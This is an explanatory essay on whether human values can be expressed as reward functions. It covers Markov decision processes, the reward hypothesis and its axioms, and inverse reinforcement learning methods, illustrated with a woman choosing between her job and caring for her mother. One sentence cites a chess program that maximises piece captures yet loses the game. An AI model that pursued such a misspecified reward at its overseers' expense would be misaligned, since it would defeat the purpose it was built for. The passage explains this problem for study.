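# Can human values and the point of a life be written as a reward function? What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about people

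## What a reward function is, and the three questions about human values

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen to an agent, and the agent's goal is to make the expected total of those numbers as large as possible. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Economists use a very similar idea, called utility, to describe how people choose. If someone could write down what a person cares about as a reward function, or if a machine could work it out by watching the person, the machine could act on that person's behalf. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether this is possible and whether it would be good.

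A woman of 58 has a secure job, and her mother has begun to need help with washing and dressing. She can keep the job or leave it to look after her mother. Her decision involves money, her mother's comfort, her own tiredness, perhaps an old promise, and the real possibility that nobody will hire her at 60. To give a machine her values as numbers, someone would have to describe what could happen, how likely each outcome is, and how much it matters to her. Economists have attempted this for women in her position. *Long-Run Consequences of Informal Elderly Care* (Korfhage and Fischer, 2023) models the choice for German women aged 55 to 67, and *Dynamic Wage and Employment Effects of Elder Parent Care* (Skira, 2012) models it for American daughters.

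### The choice as a Markov decision process

Both models are Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. An MDP divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in some state, picks one of the actions available there, receives a reward and moves to a next state. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give examples of actions ranging from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

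The state describes the agent's situation. Korfhage and Fischer use thirteen variables for it, including the woman's education, her years of work, her parents' ages and whether she has given care before. Each action combines a work choice (none, part-time or full-time) with a care choice (none, light care of 7 hours a week or intensive care of 21 hours), and she can also retire once she is old enough. She can choose care only if a relative needs it, and work only if she has a job offer.

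Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. Skira estimated some of them from a long-running survey of older Americans. Over each two-year step, a healthy mother has a 78 per cent chance of staying healthy, a 10 per cent chance of developing memory problems or needing help with daily activities, a 5 per cent chance of becoming unable to be alone for an hour, and a 7 per cent chance of dying. Transition probabilities also cover job offers. In the German model, a woman who is out of work and not yet retired has only a 6 to 9 per cent chance of getting an offer in a given year.

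The reward is the number attached to a step. In these economic models it comes from a formula that assigns weights to income, leisure and caregiving, and the economists choose weights that make the choices the model predicts resemble those in the data. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in each state. One example is "Keep the job until Mother cannot be alone."

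To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards. That figure is the return, the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the present step counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as today. For any $\gamma$ below 1, an endless stream of bounded rewards has a finite sum. Korfhage and Fischer set $\gamma$ at 0.98 a year, following earlier work, rather than estimating it from their data. At that value, a reward 34 years away counts about half as much as the same reward now.

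Since chance plays a part, the agent cannot choose its return, only its expected return. For a policy $\pi$ followed from state $s$, this is

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $E_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, weighted by its probability. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, take this to be the quantity that a rational decision maker maximises.

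### A calculation with two states

Suppose the woman has just two states, in work and out of work, and each step is a year. If she is in work and stays, she receives a reward of 5 and is in work again next year. If she leaves to care for her mother, that year brings a reward of 20, because the care matters a great deal to her, and she is out of work the year after. Each year out of work brings 2, with an 8 per cent chance of a job at the end of it. The rewards are invented. The chance of a job lies within Korfhage and Fischer's range, and the discount factor is theirs. (Their model ends at age 85; letting the years run on for ever keeps the arithmetic short.)

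If she stays for good, the value of being in work is this year's 5 plus the discounted value of being in work next year:

$$V_{\text{in}} = 5 + 0.98\,V_{\text{in}}, \quad\text{so}\quad V_{\text{in}} = 5/0.02 = 250.$$

If she is out of work, and would take the first job that came and keep it, then

$$V_{\text{out}} = 2 + 0.98\,(0.08 \times 250 + 0.92\,V_{\text{out}}), \quad\text{so}\quad V_{\text{out}} \approx 219.5.$$

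Leaving now is therefore worth $20 + 0.98 \times 219.5 \approx 235.1$. She should stay, even though a year of care has four times the reward of a year at work. Equations like this, which relate the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it, are called Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

The answer is sensitive to things other than the rewards:

| Situation | Stay in the job | Leave to care | Better choice |
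|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.98, 8% chance of a job | 250 | 235.1 | Stay |
| Discount factor 0.8, 8% chance of a job | 25 | 30.9 | Leave |
| Discount factor 0.98, employer holds the job open for a year | 250 | 265 | Leave |

Skira simulated a policy much like the one in the last row, a two-year unpaid leave with a guaranteed return. About a third of the eligible women took it. In the periods afterwards, the share of them working full-time was 49 per cent higher than in the same periods of a simulation without the leave. The women had the same preferences in both simulations.

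The two-state model doesn't record whether the woman's mother is still alive. Once the woman has found a new job, she is "in work" again and can still choose a year of care worth 20, even if her mother has died in the meantime. The state therefore lacks the Markov property, which a state has if it contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto advise treating this property as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process, so if some part of the past matters, the modeller should put it into the state. Skira's states accordingly include the mother's health and the daughter's last choices about work and care. Mathematically, a state could also include a promise made ten years ago, but the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. Thirteen variables with only three settings each give about 1.6 million states.

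### Reward, value, utility and welfare

In everyday English one might ask what caring for her mother is "worth" to this woman and mean any of four different things.

Reward belongs to a single step, like the 20 for the year of care. Value, in the technical sense, is the expected return from a state or an action onwards, like the 235.1 for leaving. Sutton and Barto, in their *Introduction*, compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased one is with one's situation. This usage is awkward for discussing human values, because people ordinarily use "a woman's values" to mean what she cares about, and in an MDP that has to go into the reward function. Her technical values are forecasts, which change when the job market changes even if she still cares about the same things.

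Utility here is a number given to a whole history. Suppose a mother and daughter have one good year together and one bad one, and then the mother dies. The daughter may care very much that the good year came last, and a utility function over histories can give that order a higher number. Suppose instead that a good year always has a reward of 10 and a bad year a reward of −10, whatever came before. With a discount factor of 0.98, good-then-bad adds up to 0.2 and bad-then-good to −0.2, so the total is higher for the order she likes less. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that such a utility can always be turned into rewards by making each step's reward equal to the change in utility at that step. But the reward for a step then depends on everything that came before it. A reward that depends only on the latest step, which they call a Markov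 reward, can represent the person's preferences only if those preferences meet further conditions.

None of these numbers means much by itself. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask what a reward of 7 means, and answer that it has a meaning only through the preferences it stands for. Multiply every reward in the two-state example by ten and the woman makes the same choice. Add 10 to every reward and each value rises by 500, so that staying beats leaving by 750 to 735.1, the same margin as before. It follows that a positive reward is no sign that a year was good for her, or a negative one that it was bad. (The added constant does matter if her choices affect how long the process lasts, because a longer life then collects it more often.)

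Welfare is how well her life goes for her, and it is not part of the MDP. Economists commonly estimate it from the fitted value function. Skira simulated women who would have started caring for a parent but could not, and calculated the payment that would restore each woman's value to what it would have been if she could. The median was $66,370 for two years, about half the price of a nursing home. This is a reasonable measure of how strongly the women preferred to give care, but it may not measure how good giving care was for them. Korfhage and Fischer mention altruism and guilt among the possible motives for caregiving, and a model of this type will represent a daughter who gives up her job out of guilt as someone who gets utility from care.

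### Existence, recovery and maximisation

There are three separate questions about the woman. Does a reward function that represents what she cares about exist? Would her behaviour reveal it? Would it be good for her if a machine, or she herself, maximised it? Someone might hold that the function exists but that no amount of observation would identify it. Someone else might think that a machine could recover it exactly but still should not maximise it, because what she is disposed to choose is not the same as what is good for her.

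The computer scientist Richard Sutton answers yes to the question of existence. His reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues set out the exact conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. Philosophers who believe that some goods are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, answer no for anyone who cares about such goods. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion on technical grounds, that a reward function can encode only goals that don't involve incomparability.

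Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, think a person's reward function can be recovered if they assume something about how people choose. Economists who fit models like the two above agree. Both usually assume that people choose rationally apart from random disturbances. One problem the two fields share, according to Rawat and Rust, is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Critics say a reward function can't be recovered from behaviour alone, because a strange choice may come from an unusual preference or from a mistake.

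Support for maximising the function is clearest in welfare economics, where a policy that raises people's fitted value counts as an improvement for them, other things equal. Philosophers who think that a good life depends on how its parts fit together, or on its coming to an end, doubt that a person should want a larger total. Many AI safety researchers oppose maximisation for a more practical reason, because any function a machine is likely to be given will leave something out. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and may find a way to take them but lose the game.

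## The view that every goal can be expressed as reward

In 2004, Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be "well thought of" as maximising expected total reward. This reward need not measure pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 conversation in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas discussed how the two can differ, as when an athlete trains through pain because of what the training leads to. Similarly, a daughter's reward for caring for her mother can be high even if she finds every month of it exhausting.

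The hypothesis is more plausible than it first sounds, because anyone who acts has to trade some things off against others. Bowling and colleagues consider a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Its designer must eventually decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in crash risk, and such decisions amount to weights in a sum. A single reward can also represent a liking or dislike of risk, and it can come from a person's thumbs-up or questionnaire answers. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, suggest using this kind of human feedback for fuzzy goals that people recognise only when they see them fulfilled.

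### Intelligence from a single reward

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Sutton and colleagues, mainly argues something else, that in a rich enough world, maximising even a simple reward takes perception, memory, planning, language and social skill. A squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects could collect more by learning about tides, persuading people to help and perhaps starting a company to gather pebbles.

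Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose reward in the game of Go was 0 until the end and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, it found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, and the same method worked for chess. This is good evidence about board games, but for richer worlds they offer a conjecture, with no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is too vague to mean much, and that its defenders mostly repeat that known abilities are consistent with it.

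Even if the thesis is true, it implies little about human values. Silver and colleagues think a squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would need much the same abilities as one that minimised hunger. If they are right, a creature's abilities are poor evidence of its reward.

### Four axioms and a utility function

A better argument for the reward hypothesis comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person who compares lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome is a lottery with only one prize.) The theorem assumes that the person's preferences meet four conditions, called axioms. A man deciding what to have for dinner can illustrate them.

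Completeness means that for any two lotteries, he prefers one or is indifferent between them. If he is offered curry or pasta, he may say he doesn't mind, but he must have an answer. Transitivity means that if he likes curry at least as much as pasta, and pasta at least as much as soup, he likes curry at least as much as soup.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves his preference between them unchanged. In symbols, where $A \succsim B$ means that he likes $A$ at least as much as $B$,

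$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$$

for any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a one in three chance that he will get home too late to cook and will have soup. If he prefers curry to pasta, he should still shop for curry. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that chance has already settled the matter but that he doesn't yet know how. If he is going to be late, the shopping makes no difference, and if he is going to be on time, he wants curry.

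Continuity means that if he ranks curry above pasta and pasta above soup, there must be some odds at which he is indifferent between pasta for certain and a gamble between curry and soup. For example, he might be indifferent when the gamble gives him a 70 per cent chance of curry.

If we give curry a utility of 1 and soup a utility of 0, that break-even point gives pasta a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ such that he prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Conversely, anyone who has such a function satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. We don't have to assume that the man has numbers in his head or cares about averages, because the utilities and the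 averaging both follow from the pattern of his preferences.

Philosophers who think that some values have no common scale reject completeness or continuity. The Allais paradox challenges independence, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites it as a reason for caution about reward. Many people would take a guaranteed $1 million over a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so by independence, someone who takes the guaranteed million should also take the 11 per cent chance.

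Bowling and colleagues answer this kind of evidence by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. A person can have a perfectly rational goal and pursue it badly. This distinction protects the theorem, but it assumes that a rational goal lies behind the inconsistent choices, which a sceptic about human reward functions would doubt.

### Rewards that depend on the whole past

In the dinner example, the outcomes are meals, but Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to histories. A history $h$ is a finite sequence of steps, and each step $t$ consists of an observation and the action the agent then takes. The preferences are about histories alone, and how the world works affects only how likely each history is. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the agent always likes the histories the first is likely to have produced at least as much as those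 the second is likely to have produced.

The four axioms give each history a utility, and the change in utility at each step can again serve as the reward:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ added at the end. If one adds up these rewards over a life, without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole life minus that of an empty history. A reward function therefore exists for anyone who satisfies the four axioms, whether they care about keeping an old promise, finishing things in a certain order, never doing the same thing twice or anything else.

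Writing down somebody's values as a history-based reward can take a very large set of numbers. Suppose a woman can observe three different things in a year and respond to each in two ways. That makes six possible steps each year, and about $2 \times 10^{23}$ possible histories over thirty years. A history-based reward may need a separate number for every history, while a reward for the latest step alone needs six. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory, or an observer with the same limits, may be unable to calculate the reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that it is also hard to learn, because the number of cases grows rapidly as the history gets longer.

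How serious this problem is depends on the person. Someone who cares about a promise needs to remember only whether they made it and whether they have kept it, but someone for whom the meaning of each year depends on all the years before it can't reduce their past to a few facts.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues then worked out when the cheap version, a Markov reward, is enough. It takes one more axiom, which they call Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference. For every step $t$ and any two futures $A$ and $B$,

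$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A.$$

Here $\sim$ means that the person is indifferent. The expression $t \cdot A$ means that $t$ happens and then $A$, $\gamma(t)$ is a discount from 0 to 1 for step $t$, and $q = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$ is a probability.

The axiom is easiest to understand when $\gamma(t) = 1$ and both probabilities are a half. Let $t$ be a year the woman spends caring for her mother, $A$ ten years in a good job and $B$ ten years out of work. She can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her either the year of care followed by the good job, or unemployment straight away. The second gives her either the year of care followed by unemployment, or the good job straight away. Both give her an even chance of the job and an even chance of the year of care. They differ only in which future comes after the year of care, and the axiom requires her to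 be indifferent between them. When $\gamma(t)$ is below 1, the axiom requires that putting $t$ before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by $\gamma(t)$, and that this factor is the same for every pair of futures.

The resulting Markov Reward Theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function $r$ and discount function $\gamma$ give the right utilities through

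$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad u(\varepsilon) = 0.$$

The left side is the utility of a history that begins with the step $t$ and continues with $h$. On the right side, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, $u(h)$ is the utility of everything after it, and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor by which the step discounts that utility. The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for the empty history, in which nothing happens. Suppose the year of care has a reward of 20 and a discount of 0.98, and the good job and unemployment have utilities of 100 and 40. Then care followed by the job has a utility of 118 and care followed by unemployment has a utility of 59.2, so the difference shrinks from 60 to 58.8.

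The main step of the proof is short. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of a history that contains only $t$. Put $A = h$ and $B = \varepsilon$ into the fifth axiom, take the utility of both sides and divide by $q$, which turns $1-q$ into $\gamma(t)$:

$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Since $u(\varepsilon)$ is zero, the second term drops out and the theorem's equation is left.

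The discount, like the rewards, is derived from the person's preferences, and it can differ from step to step. Economists who set it at 0.98 for every year, as Korfhage and Fischer do, therefore assume that women's preferences give the same discount each year, which the five axioms don't guarantee.

For a person who does satisfy the axioms, Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for finding the rewards from comparisons alone. It ranks each step taken once and each step taken twice in a row, then uses break-even odds to place them on a scale. If one year of care comes out at 20 and two in a row at 39.6, the discount for such a year must be $39.6/20 - 1 = 0.98$. *Three Dogmas* stresses that, by the same theorem, a designer who writes a goal down as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, whether or not the original goal did.

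### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues start from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. They suggest that one way to specify a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if it gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

Suppose a daughter wants to visit her mother on exactly one day each weekend and doesn't care which. There are two states, Saturday and Sunday, and two actions, visit and rest. Call the rewards for visiting and resting on Saturday $a$ and $b$, and those for visiting and resting on Sunday $c$ and $d$. Over one weekend, with a discount factor of $\gamma$ from one day to the next, the four policies have these values:

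| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Visit on Saturday, rest on Sunday | Yes | $a + \gamma d$ |
| Rest on Saturday, visit on Sunday | Yes | $b + \gamma c$ |
| Visit on both days | No | $a + \gamma c$ |
| Rest on both days | No | $b + \gamma d$ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues prove this for an abstract version with two states, and show that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities helps.

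The daughter's preferences break Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, which allows an earlier step to shrink the difference in value between two futures but not to reverse it. After a Saturday visit she would rather rest on Sunday, and after a Saturday at home she would rather visit. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that the states were badly chosen. If "Sunday after a visit" and "Sunday after a rest" are separate states, a reward of 1 for resting in the first and for visiting in the second captures her preferences. Abel and colleagues deliberately treat the states as given, which is normal for an engineer but not obviously the right way to think about a person.

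They also tested how common such tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want, so this doesn't tell us how often human goals lack a suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to write down a person's values once and for all.

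Some of their cases involve policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can rank one such policy above another, because a policy's value depends only on what happens. Bowling and colleagues see no loss here because the policies lead to the same histories, so neither is preferable. This is less clear for people. A man may want to be the kind of husband who would stand by his wife if she fell ill, even if she never does. His wish is about his policy, not his history, so the assumptions Bowling and colleagues make exclude it before any of the axioms are applied.

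Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how far one can get with a weaker condition than the fifth axiom. They call it memorylessness: when a person compares futures that start from the same state, the past makes no difference to the ranking. Each step then needs two numbers, a reward $r(t)$ and a reward multiplier $m(t)$ that scales everything afterwards, so that a trajectory $\tau$ following the step $t$ gives

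$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau).$$

This looks like the equation of Bowling and colleagues, except that $m(t)$ can be any positive number, including one above 1. The daughter in the earlier example wanted the good year with her mother to come after the bad one. With rewards of 10 and −10, no discount between 0 and 1 makes that order better. But if a bad year multiplies the reward that follows by 2 and a good year multiplies it by 1, bad-then-good comes to $-10 + 2 \times 10 = 10$ and good-then-bad to $10 - 10 = 0$. However, a second bad year in a row also counts double.

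Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get back to a plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1. Additivity implies that a person can plan one part of a life while ignoring the parts already settled. They warn that inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour may give poor results unless the agent's preferences are known to have this property.

### The triviality objection

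A hypothesis about goals that fits any possible behaviour would explain nothing. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that following any fixed policy maximises reward if the agent gets +1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does something else. Under this scheme, the woman who stays in her job has a reward for staying. Silver and colleagues concede that one can encode any behaviour this way. They therefore intend their own thesis to make a stronger claim, that abilities arise from a reward that isn't defined in terms of them, such as relief from hunger.

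The trick reproduces the woman's current behaviour but not her preferences, so it stops working when circumstances change. Under the rewards of the two-state example, she keeps her job but leaves it if her employer will hold it open for a year. With a reward of +1 for staying, she stays whatever her employer offers. Both reward functions fit what she does now, but they predict different responses to an offer of leave, and an economist could test which is right. The +1 reward also makes every departure from the policy equally bad, whether it is a careless slip or a betrayal.

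Sutton's phrase "well thought of" allows this answer. In *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. A reward that only restates the behaviour doesn't help us understand it.

So the objection fails against Markov rewards on a set of states fixed in advance. That version of the hypothesis isn't trivial, because the weekend visits are a counterexample to it. The objection is much stronger against history-based rewards. Whenever a person's choices don't fit, a defender can let the reward depend on more of the past or describe the outcomes more finely. For instance, the Allais choices satisfy independence if getting nothing when you could have had a guaranteed million is a worse outcome than plain nothing. It may be worse, but if the defender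 can make such repairs after seeing the choices, no choice could count against the hypothesis.

### Reward as notation

To sort out these disputes, Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics the distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. They treat rewards as the syntax and an ordering of policies from better to worse as the meaning. Two different reward functions can then mean the same thing if they order policies the same way, just as "Rex chased the cat" means the same as "the cat was chased by Rex".

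Only some ways of rewriting a goal preserve its meaning. One example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds the smaller goal of running faster than the day before. If the runner gets a reward for every improvement and no penalty for getting slower, the best policy is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up forever. If the penalty for slowing down exactly equals the reward for speeding up, then (ignoring discounting) a full cycle adds no reward, and the best policy for the marathon stays the same.

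Markov reward is only one of the notations that Abel and Ho compare. Average reward, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "first this, then that") can all express goals that a Markov reward can't. Researchers like Markov rewards largely because they are easy to compute with. On this view, the daughter with her weekend visits has a perfectly good goal that can't be written as a Markov reward.

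Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience will reduce to a preference ordering of some kind. In *Three Dogmas*, written with Anna Harutyunyan two years earlier, they more cautiously called preferences just another language for describing goals and thought others were likely to exist. The difference matters for the woman deciding whether to leave her job, because all the theorems above start from her preferences and so can't establish whether a ranking of possible futures captures what she cares about.

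## The view that a person's reward function can be learned from what they do

Even someone who has a reward function may be unable to write it down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A programmer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but it must also leave enough room in front and behind. The programmer has to find a weight for each addition by trial and error. Recordings of people merging safely are much easier to get than a reward function written this way.

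Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward; Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed the reverse, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Besides helping engineers, IRL might help scientists who study humans and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe. A biologist might guess that a foraging bee's reward is the nectar it collects, but the bee may be weighing nectar against distance and the danger from predators.

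According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argues for learning the reward function rather than copying the behaviour, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, whereas the reward function still applies. A program that copied the woman's policy of staying in her job, for instance, would not predict that she would accept a year's leave.

### The condition for a reward to fit

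Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit an observed policy, on the assumption that the policy is optimal. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state. Call the action that the policy takes $a_1$. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition as

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

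Here $R$ lists the reward for each state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\succeq 0$ means no entry is negative. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the state values under the observed policy, because it solves the Bellman equations $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the chosen action as under any other.

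Suppose the woman gets a reward $R_{\text{in}}$ for each year in work and $R_{\text{out}}$ for each year out of it. We see that she keeps a job when she has one and accepts a job when she is offered one, which happens in 8 per cent of years. She could instead have left or refused. The condition then comes down to $V_{\text{in}} \geq V_{\text{out}}$. With a discount factor of 0.98,

$$V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}} = \frac{R_{\text{in}} - R_{\text{out}}}{1 - 0.98 \times 0.92} \approx 10.2\,(R_{\text{in}} - R_{\text{out}}),$$

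so the condition holds whenever $R_{\text{in}} \geq R_{\text{out}}$. Her behaviour shows that she likes being in work at least as much as being out of it, and nothing more. Rewards of 5 and 2 fit, and so do 1,000 and −3, or 0 and 0. The zero reward fits any behaviour at all, since every policy is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and the main methods differ largely in how they deal with it.

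### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell choose the reward function under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the largest total margin. They cap the size of each reward, because otherwise the margin could grow without limit. They also penalize the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. A computer can solve this problem quickly with linear programming.

For the woman, with a limit of 10 and a small penalty, the method gives a reward of 10 for being in work and −10 for being out of it. If the penalty is above about 11 per unit of reward, the method gives 0 for both. The modeller chose the figure of 10, and nothing the woman did suggests that unemployment is exactly as bad for her as work is good.

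For tasks such as driving, there are too many states to give each its own reward, and the program sees only some recorded journeys. The reward is therefore a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the car in front. In the procedure The Gradient describes, the program starts with random weights and a random policy, then adjusts the weights so that the recorded behaviour earns as much more reward than that policy as possible. It finds the best policy for the new weights, adds it to the policies the recorded behaviour must outscore, and repeats.

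*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) also treats an expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. A policy that matches the expert's expected discounted total for every feature earns the same expected return, whatever the weights are. A program can therefore do as well as the expert without finding out what the expert values. Engineers have had great success using IRL this way. Arora and Doshi describe a case in which a program inferred a reward over 24 features from an expert pilot's flights, and a remote-controlled helicopter used that reward to learn advanced manoeuvres. But matching the pilot's performance is not enough to show what the pilot cares about.

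Maximum margin methods also handle inconsistent behavior badly. Suppose a man passes a bakery every day and buys a doughnut on 8 days out of 10. If the doughnut is better than going without, he chose wrongly on two days, and if it is worse, he chose wrongly on eight. All ten choices are optimal only under a reward that values both options equally, which seems wrong because he usually buys the doughnut.

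### Boltzmann rationality and the doughnut

The usual remedy is to assume that people tend to choose better options but do so with random errors. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then carrying on, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The rationality parameter $\beta$ determines how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come close to always choosing the best.

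If a doughnut has no later consequences, the difference in $Q$ between buying and not buying is just the difference in reward. Dividing the probability of buying by the probability of not buying gives

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} = e^{\beta (r_{\text{doughnut}} - r_{\text{none}})}, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta\,(r_{\text{doughnut}} - r_{\text{none}}) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

If $\beta = 1$, the doughnut's reward is higher by 1.39. If $\beta = 2$, the difference is 0.69, and if $\beta = 0.5$, it is 2.77. The purchases determine only the product of the man's rationality, $\beta$, and the strength of his preference, so the modeller has to assume a value for one to calculate the other.

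We can measure the strength of the man's preference only because he is inconsistent. If he had bought a doughnut on all ten days, no finite difference in reward would fit best, because a larger one would always make his behaviour slightly more probable.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined this choice rule with Bayes' theorem. Their method starts with a prior, the probability of each possible reward function before any behaviour is observed. It then calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each reward function, and multiplies the two to get updated probabilities. There are usually too many reward functions to list, so an algorithm samples them.

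Suppose we think it equally likely that the man is indifferent to doughnuts and that buying one gives him 1.39 more reward than not buying one, with $\beta = 1$. Eight purchases in ten days are 6.9 times as probable if he likes doughnuts, so the probability that he does rises from 50 to 87 per cent. Eighty purchases in a hundred days would make the ratio more than 200 million. The zero reward fits any behaviour if people choose perfectly, but with $\beta = 1$ it predicts that he buys a doughnut half the time, so his purchases are evidence against it. If two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, however, their relative probability stays at whatever the prior made it, no matter how much data we collect. Rawat and Rust point out that the maximum margin method amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a particular prior, in which most rewards are likely to be close to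 zero.

### Maximum entropy

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum entropy IRL. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it matches the person's average for each feature, but many policies can do this. A man who buys a doughnut every day for eight days and then goes without for two has the same average as a man with an 80 per cent chance of buying one each day. Maximum entropy IRL selects the matching policy that is hardest to predict (entropy is a measure of unpredictability), because any other choice would assume a pattern that the averages give no evidence for. In the doughnut example, it selects the 80 per cent chance each day.

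The resulting policy always has the Boltzmann form, and the same calculation produces the reward weights. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and works backwards from the last states to find how likely each action is. It then works forwards to predict how much of each feature the person would accumulate. It raises a feature's weight if the person actually accumulates more of it than predicted, and lowers the weight if they accumulate less. With a weight of 0, the algorithm predicts that the man buys a doughnut half the time. He actually buys one 80 per cent of the time, so the algorithm raises the weight until it reaches 1.39, where the prediction matches his behaviour.

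For a single choice like this one, the Bayesian and maximum entropy methods agree, but they can disagree when one choice leads to another. In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model, a person may make a mistake now but values each option as if they would choose perfectly afterwards. In the maximum entropy model, the value of an option also depends on the randomness of later choices.

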